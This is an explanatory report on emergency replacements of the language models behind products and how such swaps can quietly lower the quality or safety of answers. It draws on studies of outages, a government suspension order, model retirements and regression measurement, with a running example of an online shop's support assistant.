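# Emergency AI model swaps: how an untested replacement can lower quality or safety unnoticed, and how to check it

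## What an emergency model swap is, and why the usual alarms miss its effects

Many software products depend on a language model, a program that writes text in reply to text. Most of these products rent the model from a provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, sending it each request over the internet and receiving an answer. When the model becomes unavailable, the product stops working until its operator finds another one. In an emergency model swap, the operator replaces the unavailable model at short notice with one that has not yet passed the product's usual tests.

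Suppose the model behind an online shop's customer-support assistant stops responding on a Saturday evening, and customers see an error message. The engineer on call changes the model name in the source code to that of a different model and restarts the service. The error messages stop within minutes. The primary model is the one the shop built and tested its assistant on, and the replacement model is the one that now handles the requests.

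The code change in a model swap is often small. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) examined 3,931 code changes that moved open-source applications off models their providers had shut down. In 94% of them, developers had to edit source code because they had written the model's name directly into it, and 93% simply replaced the old name with a new one. Not all of these swaps were emergencies, but an emergency swap is made the same way.

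An operator can also arrange the swap in advance by setting up a fallback, an automatic or manual rule that sends a request to another model when the first one fails or is blocked. Many companies keep these rules in a gateway, a layer of software between the product and several providers. When the fallback is automatic, nobody has to edit anything at the time, so the swap may go unnoticed.

### One request, before and after

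A customer writes that she bought a coat in the sale five weeks ago and asks whether she can still return it. The application builds a prompt from the shop's standing instructions, its returns policy, the conversation so far and the new question. The model then writes an answer, which the instructions require to have a fixed structure, with one field for the reply and one for an action such as opening a return. An output parser, a short piece of ordinary code, separates the two fields. The customer reads the reply, and the shop's systems carry out the action.

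The swap changes only the model, but the engineers fitted everything else to the primary model. They reworded the instructions until that model followed them, and they wrote the parser around the way it lays out its answers. Engineers notice some of the resulting mismatches at once. For example, Kim found replacement models that rejected a setting the old model had accepted, such as the parameter that limits answer length, so changing the model name was not enough to restore service.

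Changes in format are harder to notice. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) sent the same 300 instruction-following prompts, 50 times each, to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changing only the model's name in the request. The newer model scored 3.9 percentage points lower under strict scoring, which allows no deviation in format, but only 0.04 points lower under loose scoring, which ignores surface differences in layout. So the effect of the same upgrade depends heavily on the parser that reads the answers, and on these prompts a strict parser would have rejected about four more answers in every hundred.

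Whether a lost answer is visible from outside depends on how the programmer told the software to handle errors. If the shop's parser raises an error when it cannot read the action field, an alarm may go off. If it assumes "no action" instead, the customer gets a friendly reply and no return label. Kim's collection includes applications whose error handling showed an apologetic chat message when the model stopped working, and a dog-breed identifier that answered "Golden Retriever" every time.

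A replacement model can also give a wrong answer in the correct format. For example, it might reply in good English, and in the right fields, that customers have sixty days to return sale items when the shop's policy allows thirty.

### What operations dashboards measure

The people who run a service watch a dashboard, a page of live measurements with alarms attached. Google's *Monitoring Distributed Systems*, a chapter of its handbook on running large services, recommends four measurements above all others: latency (how long a request takes), traffic (how many requests arrive), errors (the share that fail) and saturation (how full the machines are). Operators usually add uptime, the share of time in which the service responds. Tools for language models mostly follow this pattern. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI metrics*, a draft standard for naming measurements, lists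 four client-side measurements: how many tokens (word fragments) a request used, how long the request took, how long the first piece of the answer took to arrive, and how long each further piece took.

The sixty-day answer does well on all of these. The provider's server returned HTTP status 200, the code for success, the text arrived in a second or two, and the parser found both fields. The dashboard therefore records another successful request, which is what the engineer hopes to see after the outage.

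Xu and Wu's data give little reason to rely on an alarm on token use to detect a worse model. On a set of olympiad mathematics problems, the move from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 would have set off such an alarm by cutting the average request from 8,098 tokens to 4,150, but accuracy rose from 45.7% to 53.0%. The alarm would have missed the next move, to GPT-5.6 Sol, because the token count barely changed, to 4,211, while accuracy fell to 48.9%.

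Engineers knew about this kind of gap long before language models. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) describes cloud systems in which applications had problems that the failure detectors missed. Google's chapter counts a success code with the wrong content as an "implicit" error and warns that "only end-to-end system tests can detect" it. Such a test is easy to write for an ordinary web page, since the right content is known beforehand. But a support assistant answers thousands of differently worded questions, and a person or a program has to judge each answer.

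*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, distinguishes operational monitoring, which checks whether the system maintains consistent service, from functionality monitoring, which checks whether it still works as intended. An emergency swap restores service but doesn't show that the system still works as intended. Functionality monitoring is also weak in practice. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations can reliably assess the quality of their outputs in production beyond error rates and latency.

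In the best-known case of a fluent wrong answer, which did not involve a model swap, Air Canada's support chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a bereavement fare after his trip. The airline's policy did not allow this, and a Canadian tribunal held the airline liable. Bajaj (2026), in *Evaluation Blindness*, notes that no part of the system checked the chatbot's claims against the policy before the passenger read them. Bajaj classes failures as immediate if an alert reveals them within minutes, delayed if they come to light after hours or days, and silent if only an audit, a complaint or a manual review reveals them, often weeks later. Of 36 production incidents that Bajaj could verify from public sources, 53% were silent. That share is hard to generalise, because court files and published post-mortems are unlikely to be representative of all failures, and failures that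 nobody found cannot be counted.

Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, followed a single system more closely, a personal assistant with 4,286 automated tests. Over eight weeks, Wu documented 22 incidents that had stayed hidden for between 13 hours and 60 days. The study included only incidents that the automated indicators had missed for a time, so the fact that checks passed during them proves little. It is more informative that a person reading the system's output eventually noticed the problem in roughly 70% of cases.

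There is less direct evidence on fallbacks. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) describes an eleven-second outage during which the software rerouted a conversation to a second provider. Every health check passed and the status code was 200, but the user had to start again because the replacement model had received only the latest message. The paper also reports an experiment with 750 simulated failures. A fallback that forwarded the whole conversation preserved the context 99.2% of the time, while one that forwarded only the last message almost never did. This result is less informative than the anecdote because Pandey and Singh designed the second fallback to discard the history, and they say that a common gateway resends the identical request, which would normally include it. The anecdote shows that health checks can pass while a conversation is broken, but not how often this happens.

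*FailureAtlas* (2026), by the same two engineers, whose company has its own gateway, concludes that loud failures get repaired because alarms alert someone to them, while silent ones persist unnoticed. Its catalogue has only five entries, two of them silent, so it illustrates this point more than it proves it.

### Regressions, and what it takes to see one

A regression is a change after which the product does worse at something it did acceptably before. A silent regression is one that sets off none of the operator's existing alarms. Bajaj distinguishes failures that no available signal could reveal from failures that a known check would have caught if anyone had installed it. The wrong returns policy is a failure of the second kind.

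The check compares the replacement's outputs with the primary model's. It needs an evaluation set, which is a fixed collection of requests with a way to grade the answers. For the shop, this might be a few hundred past customer questions with notes on what a correct reply must contain. It also needs a baseline, which is the primary model's stored outputs and scores on those same requests. Unless people read every output, it needs an automated grader, which is a program, often another language model, that scores them. Rao and colleagues, who drew on the literature and three workshops with practitioners, list nearly the same items as unsolved: performance baselines, systematic comparison of models, and reliable reference answers.

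In an emergency, the baseline is hard to get. The shop can write test questions on Saturday night and find a grader, but it cannot collect the primary model's answers while that model is down. If nobody stored them earlier, the shop can still judge whether the replacement's answers are good, but it is much harder to tell whether they are worse than last week's.

### Two neighbouring situations

An emergency swap differs from a planned migration in its timing. In a planned migration, the operator chooses the date, or at least knows it, and can run both models side by side while both are still available. Most of the good measurements of what happens when models change come from planned migrations or from laboratory comparisons built like them. They apply to emergencies in one respect, since the same two models will differ in the same way whatever the reason for the change, but they don't show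 how well an operator in a hurry will cope with the difference. Even a retirement announced months ahead becomes an emergency for a team that missed the announcement.

A provider may also change a model without changing its name, in which case the operator has made no decision and may not know that anything is different. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports hourly checks of 189 endpoints (the addresses to which products send their requests) over more than four months. The checks tracked the probabilities that a model assigns to its next token, which shift when the model changes. They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers. When asked, two of the providers declined to give details, though one of them said it makes changes regularly. Changes to a model's standing instructions can also go unannounced. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) cites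 three incidents in 2025 in which altered standing instructions reached the chatbot Grok.

*Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) treats the substitution of one model for another and drift within a single named model as related but separate problems that call for different detection methods. For the operator, the difference is that after an emergency swap somebody knows, or could find out from the gateway's settings, that a different model is answering and since when. The operator therefore has a date from which to start looking for effects.

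### Why a better average can still break things

Suppose the shop did have a baseline. On an evaluation set of 1,000 requests the primary model gets 800 right and the replacement gets 820 right. By that measure the replacement is better, and a hurried engineer might stop there. Request by request, the results could look like this:

| | Replacement right | Replacement wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
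| Primary right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Primary wrong | 80 | 120 | 200 |
| Total | 820 | 180 | 1,000 |

Sixty requests are negative flips, meaning that the old model handled them correctly and the new one gets them wrong. The average still rose because the new model correctly handles 80 other requests that the old one got wrong. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) gives a real example of a negative flip from an update of the open model Qwen. When asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the old version gave the expected answer, the blue whale, and the new version answered with the howler monkey.

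Scores of 800 and 820 are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 180. The replacement got 180 questions wrong, and the old model might have got anywhere from none to all of those right. The two totals show only that 20 more answers changed from wrong to right than from right to wrong.

Published rates need care because papers use different denominators. Sheng and Lu divide by the requests that the old model got right, which gives 60 out of 800, or 7.5%. *Positive-Congruent Training* (Yan, Xiong and colleagues, 2020) divides by all requests, which gives 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. The flip rate is the share of test requests on which exactly one of the two models is correct, here 140 out of 1,000, or 14%. For an operator, the 7.5% is usually the most useful, because it is the chance that something that worked before the swap has stopped working.

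The example's proportions are realistic. Xu and Wu compared three upgrades on three public test sets, and the average score rose in six of the nine combinations. In those six, between 4.4% and 8.3% of all items got reliably worse, meaning a statistically significant drop of at least 20 percentage points in how often the model answered correctly over 50 attempts. They chose test sets on which the models still made mistakes, so the share of worse items might be smaller on an easier workload. Repeated attempts matter because the same model can answer the same question differently on different attempts, so some of the example's 60 flips in a single run would be chance.

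A count of flips also doesn't show which requests flipped. Sixty errors spread across questions about opening hours and sizes are a nuisance, but if all sixty concern refunds, the shop has been promising customers money it does not owe.

### The trade

The engineer who changes the line ends a visible outage but introduces an unknown change in quality and safety. The outage was easy to measure in minutes and in customers left without an answer. The change that follows has no such measure, and it could be for better or worse. Quality may improve, as it did on average in the example and on many individual items in every comparison that Xu and Wu ran. Safety can change too, because models differ in which requests they refuse and how they handle dangerous ones, and a dashboard records harmful answers as successes, just as it does wrong ones.

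A replacement model is "untested" until someone has run it with the shop's prompt, the shop's parser and the questions that the shop's customers ask. This is true even if its developer tested it for months and it leads every public ranking. An untested model may work well, but the operator doesn't yet know whether it will.

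## What forces a swap, and how little is checked when it happens

An outage at the provider is the most obvious reason for an emergency swap. In 2026, operators also lost models because of a government order, a change in their own organisation's purchasing rules, and retirement, when a provider permanently shuts down an old model. These causes differ in how much warning the operator gets and whether the model comes back, and both affect whether the operator can still collect a baseline from the primary model.

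### Outages

On the morning of Thursday 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at once. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages at these services are common but that it is unusual for all three to go down together. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI reported a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, an outage at its Memphis computing centre. SpaceXAI also apologised to its "impacted compute partners", but nobody has confirmed a common cause.

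The failures affected businesses that use these models in their own products as well as people chatting with them. Anthropic's API, which other software uses to send requests to Claude, returned unusually many errors from about 9:26 a.m. to 12:16 p.m. Eastern time. SpaceXAI's APIs failed too. OpenAI's explanation covered only ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, so it is less clear what happened to other companies' products that use OpenAI's models. According to Duke OIT's *AI* (2026), the status log of Duke University's IT office, other applications that rely on those models might also have had trouble.

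Ticong (2026) compared the companies' incident records in *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* and found that all three services had problems at the same time for 93 minutes, which matches the period from OpenAI's first errors at 10:43 to Claude's recovery at 12:16. The figure may overstate the overlap, because OpenAI said it had fixed its routing error by about 11:17 and then had a second spell of errors later.

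When several providers fail together, an operator's prepared replacement may fail too. During that overlap, a shop whose assistant ran on Claude and fell back to Grok would still have had an outage. Another Claude model would not have helped much, since Anthropic's incident record listed seven of them, from the newest Mythos and Fable models back to Opus 4.6, according to the technology site Notebookcheck. Google's Gemini was the only one of the four big services without an official outage notice, although some users reported problems with it. An engineer looking for any model that still worked might have chosen Gemini, whether or not the shop had ever tried it.

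Operators may also choose a replacement using out-of-date information. Duke logged the OpenAI problem first and added Claude's at 11:29, about two hours after Claude's errors began. Anyone who used the log before then to pick a substitute for OpenAI's models could have switched to one that was already failing.

It is harder to say how often outages force this choice. Ookla runs Downdetector, a website that collects reports from people who cannot use a service. It examined 471 days of US reports up to mid-April 2026 and counted the days on which a service drew more than ten times its own median number of daily reports. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) gives the combined totals for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot: 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025, 16 in the last quarter of that year, and 51 in the first quarter of 2026. If two services passed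 the threshold on the same date, Ookla counted it twice.

Part of that rise probably comes from growth in users. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51 days, and it had drawn almost no reports until the middle of July 2025. Ookla took the median over the whole period, so those quiet months lower Claude's median. A fault of the same severity crosses the threshold more easily in 2026, when Claude has many more users to report it. The other three services together had 12 high-disruption days in that quarter, and ChatGPT's typical daily number of reports was lower in April 2026 than a year before.

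User reports are also a poor guide to how outages affect businesses that rent models. On 3 September, US reports peaked at more than 35,000 for ChatGPT and about 1,400 for Claude, which probably reflects the size of each chatbot's audience more than the length or severity of the failure. The provider's own figures are more useful. Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that its API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026. For the remaining 20 hours or so, a product built on Claude had to show an error or use something else.

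Some of these failures start in the cloud services that host the models. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla*, a summary of the same research by an engineers' society, cites a fault at Amazon's AWS in October 2025 that drew more than 315,000 US reports, and one at Microsoft's Azure nine days later that drew nearly 96,000. Two models from different developers can fail together if the operator rents both through the same cloud.

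Outages come without warning and usually end within hours. If an engineer starts a careful test of the replacement when the errors begin, the primary model may be back before the test finishes, so engineers have little incentive to run one.

### A government order

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those inside the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company had to disable both models abruptly for every customer to comply. This was because the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

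Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. It disputed that the finding justified withdrawing a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". Greenberg Traurig, a law firm, described the directive as the first known US use of export control powers of this kind, so few operators can have planned for one. The suspension began on a Friday evening and lasted until 1 July.

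That weekend, new Fable 5 sessions moved to the user's default model or to Claude Opus 4.8, an older Anthropic model, while API calls to Fable 5 returned errors, according to Claude Marketplaces, a site that covers Claude and its tools. A business that called the API directly and had no fallback had a visible outage, and its engineers had to decide what to do. Fable also passes some blocked requests to Opus models in ordinary operation, according to Anthropic's support pages.

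Other businesses used Fable 5 through a company that chose the replacement for them. Cosmic, whose customers use its platform to run AI agents (programs in which a model carries out multi-step tasks), rerouted every agent and workflow that used Fable 5 to Opus 4.8. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* describes this as a service to customers, who had "zero downtime" and didn't have to change any settings. It recommends Opus 4.8 as the default for most content and agent workflows, but a customer who had spent weeks fitting instructions to Fable 5 needed to know whether Opus 4.8 suited their own workflow. The agents stayed on Opus 4.8 after Fable 5 came back, unless the customer changed them by hand.

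A gateway can also return an error instead of substituting another model. According to LLM Gateway's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, requests that named Fable 5 got an error with HTTP status 410, the code for something permanently gone, while the gateway's automatic routing skipped the model. LLM Gateway attributed the suspension to "a usage-policy matter with Anthropic" and did not mention the government's order, so the two may be separate events. Cosmic's approach spares the customer an outage, but the customer may not notice the new model. When the gateway returns an error, the product stops working, but the customer's engineers know they need to choose a replacement and can test it first.

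Providers' notices gave them little help with that choice. AWS, which also sells access to Claude models, announced that it had revoked access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in all regions. It told customers they could keep using the other models, including Opus 4.8, "in full confidence", according to a copy of the notice on IsDown, a site that collects outage reports (*Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access*, 2026). AWS could confirm that Opus 4.8 was available, but it couldn't know whether a product built around Fable 5 would work as well on it. IsDown listed the incident as "Minor", which is reasonable for a cloud service that offers many other models, but not for a product that ran on Fable 5.

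### A purchasing decision

An operator can also lose permission to use a model that is still running. On 27 February 2026 President Trump directed US government agencies to remove Anthropic's tools from their systems. Nextgov/FCW's *State offloads Claude as underpinning model in flagship StateChat* reports that the State Department then moved its internal chatbot, StateChat, from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Employees who had built custom assistants on Claude had until 6 March, one week after the directive, to move them to a government-approved model from another company.

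The change moved StateChat's knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data ends, back by thirteen months. An internal document that Nextgov/FCW obtained lists the new cutoff as May 2024. An unnamed person familiar with the system gave the old cutoff as June 2025. Training data that ends in May 2024 cannot include the result of that November's US presidential election. If a diplomat asks about a foreign government that took office in early 2025, the model can answer correctly only if the software around it supplies newer information. Otherwise it may reply that it has no information, or it may describe the previous government in confident, well-formed sentences.

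The only effect on StateChat that Nextgov/FCW describes is the cutoff, which is easy to look up before a swap. The article mentions no comparison of the two models' answers on the department's own work. A spokesperson said the department was taking all necessary steps to comply with the directive. But the directive concerned the supplier, not the quality of the product, so a worse replacement would also have complied.

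### Retirement

Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June 2026, three days after the Fable 5 order. This time customers had 62 days' notice. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models, but as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic promises at least 60 days. Google publishes an earliest possible shutdown date for its finished models and gives at least two weeks' notice for previews. With that much notice, customers could plan their migration for every retirement.

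Kim measured how developers used the warning by searching GitHub, a site where programmers store and publish source code, for commits. A commit is a recorded change to a program, with a short message from the programmer. Kim kept commits whose messages named a retired model along with words such as "deprecated" or "migrate", which left 22,555 commits from 17,703 projects. The data runs to September 2026. Kim matched 5,139 of the commits to an official retirement by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and 3,933 of those involved a model the provider had already shut down.

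Keyword searches return false matches, so two researchers independently read a sample of 300 matched commits. They agreed that only 62% were real migrations away from the retired model. Many of the others only updated a model list or a documentation page. False matches were more common before shutdown dates than after, so Kim reweighted the results. This raised the share of migrations made after the shutdown date from 72% in the raw data to an estimated 82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 79% to 84%.

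The median change came 39 days after the shutdown. Of the changes made after the shutdown, only 9% came within a week and 55% within three months. But a late change is not always an emergency. The two researchers classed 40% of the real migrations after shutdown as repairs to a broken product, 45% as planned changes with no mention of breakage, and 14% as tidying up. Some programmers may have stopped using the model earlier and cleaned up the code afterwards, while others may not have mentioned the breakage in their message. Since 82% of migrations came after shutdown, the 40% figure suggests that about a third of all migrations repaired something that had already failed.

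Some swaps were certainly emergencies. In the week after Anthropic shut down Claude 3.5 Haiku, programmers made 25 times as many swaps as in an average week of the previous two months. The same thing happened with Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Opus 4.1. Several programmers learned of a model's retirement from an error message, in some cases probably because the provider had sent its warning to a contractor who set up the account.

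Longer notice goes with fewer late changes, but the pattern is uneven. These are Kim's raw shares for seven of the retirements:

| Retired model or service | Days of notice | Changes made after shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 60 | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 62 | 79% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114 | 98% |
| GPT-4 Turbo preview | 181 | 59% |
| GPT-4 vision preview | 183 | 97% |
| GPT-4o realtime preview | 234 | 71% |
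| OpenAI Assistants API | 365 | 14% |

Kim estimates that when the notice period grows by a factor of about 2.7, the odds of a late migration fall by roughly three quarters. For example, if nine migrations in ten were late after 60 days' notice, about seven in ten would be late after 160 days. But much of this effect seems to come from the retirement of the Assistants API, an OpenAI service for building assistants, which is the only one with a low share of late migrations. Leaving it meant rewriting part of the program, and Kim acknowledges that this may itself have encouraged people to plan. Among the other retirements, an average of 87% of migrations were late in five with 60 to 76 days' notice, compared with 77% in five with 179 to 234 days. So six months' notice helps somewhat, but most developers still miss the date.

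Popularity, a gateway and experience of an earlier retirement made no visible difference to how often projects were late. Projects with more than a hundred stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, were late as often as projects with none. Projects that already sent their requests through a gateway or similar layer were late 70% of the time, against 72% for those without one. Kim also found 85 projects that had gone through at least two retirements. They were late 73% of the time at both the first and later ones, though they fixed the later ones faster. That sample is too small to rule out a moderate improvement in the late rate.

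Of these developers, about 70% of those who named their new model stayed with the company that had retired the old one, typically taking its recommended successor. Another 16% added a second provider alongside the first, and only 8% moved to a different provider. After a retirement, then, operators usually switch to a newer model from the same family, whereas an outage or a ban on one supplier may push them to a different company's model.

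OpenAI scheduled its largest model retirement for 23 October 2026, too late to be included in Kim's data. The retirement covered o1, o3-mini, o4-mini, GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, and customers had 184 days' notice.

### Signs of testing

Kim's data is also the best available indication of how often developers check a replacement. Only 4.5% of the matched commit messages mentioned an evaluation or regression tests. About 11% of the changes added a line of code that checked or evaluated something, and about 8% altered the prompts. Since about 93% of migrations changed only the model's name, most of the replacement models received prompts written for their predecessors.

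These figures probably understate the amount of testing. A programmer can try twenty questions by hand, or run a full evaluation in another system, and still write only "update model name" in the commit message. The study covers only public code, much of which may come from small or experimental projects, and a bank that rents the same models may have stricter rules. The study also leaves out developers who switched without naming the old model and those who abandoned the project. Still, if thorough testing were routine, developers would probably mention it in more than one commit message in twenty.

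Silent failures, which the researchers found in 14 (8%) of the 180 real migrations they checked for them, are a further reason for doubt. In these cases the retired model had stopped answering and the program's error handling hid this, as with the "Golden Retriever" dog-breed identifier. One developer wrote that AI analysis "had been failing silently in production", which had gone on for weeks after Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash. These failures happened before the swap, while the program had no working model. A team that can miss that for weeks is unlikely to notice that a replacement gives slightly worse answers.

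Kim did not measure the quality of any product's output, and the companies' notices and the news reports on the outages, the Fable 5 order and StateChat contain no scores from before and after a swap. These sources show that operators risk a silent regression, often with little sign of testing, but they don't show how large it might be. StateChat's knowledge cutoff moved back thirteen months, which is the closest any of these accounts comes to a measured change, but that figure does not measure the quality of the answers diplomats received.

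## How output quality changes when another model gets the same prompts

*Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the few before-and-after measurements from a real product, a search tool for business databases sold by the company Tursio. The tool uses language models to turn questions in ordinary English into database queries. Tursio built it in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4-32k, which passed every regression test. When the engineers ran the same prompts on two newer models, GPT-4.1 passed 98% of the tests and GPT-4.5-preview passed 97.3%.

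This was a planned migration, and the new models could not outscore the old one because it started at 100%. Still, a small loss matters in a product like this because one search triggers 33 model calls on average. If one call in a thousand went wrong independently, about 3% of searches would include a faulty call.

### Prompts fitted to the old model

Tursio's old prompt for picking out search filters was a few lines long. It contained some examples and instructions to write column names with underscores and without quotation marks. GPT-4-32k handled the rest correctly, but GPT-4.1 didn't. It left out the command that sorts results by date when a user's question included "over time" or "last three months". Both new models also treated a column named TIMES_LATE as a date.

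In advice quoted by Tripathi and colleagues, OpenAI warns that GPT-4.1 follows explicit instructions more closely and infers unstated rules less. A prompt that worked because the old model inferred what the developers meant can therefore lack instructions the new one needs. A replacement can also follow an existing instruction too literally. If the shop's engineers wrote "keep it very short" because the primary model gave long answers, the replacement may answer a question about returns with "Yes, within thirty days" and leave out the condition that the coat must be unworn.

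Some of these mistakes are visible. A query fails if it names a column that doesn't exist. But a query without the sorting command runs normally, and the user gets the right figures in the wrong order.

Tursio fixed its prompts by spelling everything out, and some grew from a few lines to a page. GPT-4.1 then passed every test. The first migration took a couple of months. The procedure Tursio developed from it cut the time to a couple of weeks, which is still too slow for an emergency, when an operator has only hours.

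Experiments on moving prompts between models give mixed results. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), 11 models each received instructions optimised for another model, and accuracy was on average 1.4 percentage points lower than with their usual instructions. In *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026), borrowed prompts raised accuracy on chess puzzles in 31 of 49 pairings, lowered it in 16 and made no difference in two. Neither experiment compares prompts tuned for the replacement with prompts tuned for the primary model, which would show what the shop stands to lose. Earlier research suggests that this difference is common. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) reviews that work and reports that the best prompt templates don't carry over even between models of one family.

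The effect of a swap can also be small. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) compared how well three models kept to an agent's rules under pressure. All three complied between 93% and 98% of the time, and the largest gap between any two was 3.3 points.

### Formats and request settings

GPT-4.5-preview sometimes returned its answer to Tursio's software in the wrong format, or added remarks such as "could not find ..", and the parser failed. Prompts often teach a format by example, and short examples seem to work less well on other models. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) cut example prompts to the shortest version that still worked on one model, then ran them on five others. Most still worked, but one from Llama-3.3-70B, about 29 tokens long, produced the required output only about half the time on other models, and one from Qwen-2.5-32b failed on all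 five. A longer Qwen prompt, of about 97 tokens, worked 93% of the time. Operators who have trimmed prompts to save money may therefore have made them less likely to work on a replacement model.

A replacement may also reject a request's settings, as in the cases Kim found. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* lists several more requests that return an error, such as those that switch off the model's reasoning or supply the first words of its answer.

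Settings that the application leaves out cause problems that are harder to notice, because each model has its own defaults. For example, the reasoning effort setting controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 defaults to medium effort and Fable 5.2 to high. A request that omits the setting still succeeds when it moves from Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, and Anthropic warns that the change appears "only as different cost, latency, and results". GPT-5.4 defaults to no reasoning, according to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*. If the shop ran on Opus 5.5, never set the effort and switched to GPT-5.4 during an outage, its assistant would answer without reasoning first.

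A gateway can hide a mismatch between a request's settings and the replacement model. OpenRouter, which passes requests to many providers, removes certain settings that the receiving model doesn't support, so that fallback requests keep working. One of these settings turns on a slower mode in which GPT-5.6 makes several passes over a problem. After a fallback, a request that depended on that mode gets an ordinary answer and a success code. LiteLLM, another gateway, translates the reasoning setting into the form that Fable 5.1 accepts. Both approaches prevent an outage, but the engineer doesn't see the error message that would have pointed to the mismatch.

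### Tool calls

A tool is a function in the application that the model can ask to run, such as one that looks up an order. Some applications force the model to call a tool, so that it can't discuss an order without looking it up first. Claude Opus 5 supports forced calls, but Fable 5.2 returns an error. Anthropic advises developers to name the tool in the instructions and let the model decide whether to call it.

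An engineer might replace the forced lookup with an instruction late on Saturday, try it twice and see the lookup run both times. But an instruction doesn't guarantee that the model will do the lookup. If the model skips it for one customer in fifty, it may tell that customer her parcel is on its way when the warehouse has cancelled it. Lookups per conversation would fall slightly, but few shops have an alarm for that.

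### Knowledge, caution and length

A model's knowledge cutoff matters when the answer isn't in the prompt. The shop supplies its returns policy with every request, so any competent model can quote it. But a customer might ask whether a case fits a phone that went on sale in March 2026. GPT-6 Astra's training data runs to 30 April 2026, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page, so it may know the phone's size. A model with an earlier cutoff may give the size of last year's phone. StateChat's users faced the same risk when its model's cutoff moved to an earlier date.

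Models also differ in how often they give an unsupported answer when information is missing. Suppose the shop's search for a coat's washing instructions finds nothing. The primary model reports this and refers the customer to staff, while the replacement recommends a plausible temperature. The customer is happier with the replacement's answer at first, and finds out that it is wrong only when she washes the coat. OpenAI's *Upgrading to GPT-5.5* lists weak handling of empty search results as a reason to revise a prompt. Excessive caution is easier to notice because it sends more customers to staff. The next section covers refusals of harmful requests.

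In Tursio's failures, GPT-4.1 was sometimes too cautious, leaving out filters it should have inferred, and sometimes not cautious enough, making up column names. Which model is more cautious therefore depends on the task.

Answer length can change as well. The same OpenAI guide warns of answers that become "too verbose, too dense, or hard to scan". A longer answer may only annoy the reader, but many applications set a maximum length, and the parser can't read an answer that reaches it before the action field is complete. Fable 5.2's reasoning counts toward the limit, and Anthropic notes that a small limit can leave no room for any text. Some developers used a line such as "answer directly" to keep the previous version from reasoning, but that line no longer works at medium effort and above.

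### Thresholds in later software

In many products, other software acts on a number that the model outputs. Suppose the shop asks the model to score how likely each message is to be a complaint, from 0 to 100, and sends every message above 80 to a manager. The primary model scores 50 of the day's 1,000 messages above 80. The replacement ranks the messages in the same order but scores each one 15 points lower, so only 10 reach the manager.

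The replacement is just as good at recognising complaints, and a threshold of 65 would restore the old result. An accuracy test that compared only the rankings would not reveal the problem. A sudden drop in the manager's workload would be a clue, though after an outage it could be mistaken for an improvement.

### A swap in the middle of a conversation

If the primary model fails halfway through a conversation, the replacement has to continue a transcript it did not write. To do that, it first has to receive the transcript. ContinuityBench, a benchmark by Pandey and Singh, tests this with 150 artificial conversations. In each one, the user mentions a fact at the start, such as a favourite cuisine, talks about other things, and then asks the model to recall the fact. The primary model fails when that question is asked, so the replacement has to answer it.

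When the fallback forwarded the whole conversation, the replacement missed the fact in only six of 750 trials, mostly by giving a partial answer, such as a month and year without the day. The trials were 150 conversations run five times each, with one or two misses per run, so the result is less precise than 750 separate conversations would give. Pandey and Singh published the study in July 2026 but used models from 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Newer models would probably do at least as well. Recalling one fact is much easier than continuing a complicated complaint.

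A fault in Pandey and Singh's test software may be more useful to operators. An early version worked almost perfectly with five conversations at once. With 100 at once, successful recall fell to about 28%, because the software mixed up the stored histories and sent the replacement model pieces of other conversations. A gateway that stores histories could have the same fault, and many conversations move at once during an outage. In the shop, one customer might then read about another customer's order.

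Even a complete transcript may lack the old model's reasoning. Claude models return their reasoning in separate blocks, which the application sends back with the next message. Opus 5.5 can't read the blocks that Fable 5.2 writes, so when a conversation moves from Fable to Opus, Anthropic's servers remove them and the request still succeeds. Opus has to continue from the customer's messages and the tool calls, without Fable's reasoning for those calls. Developers can get a list of the removed blocks only if they turn on an optional feature.

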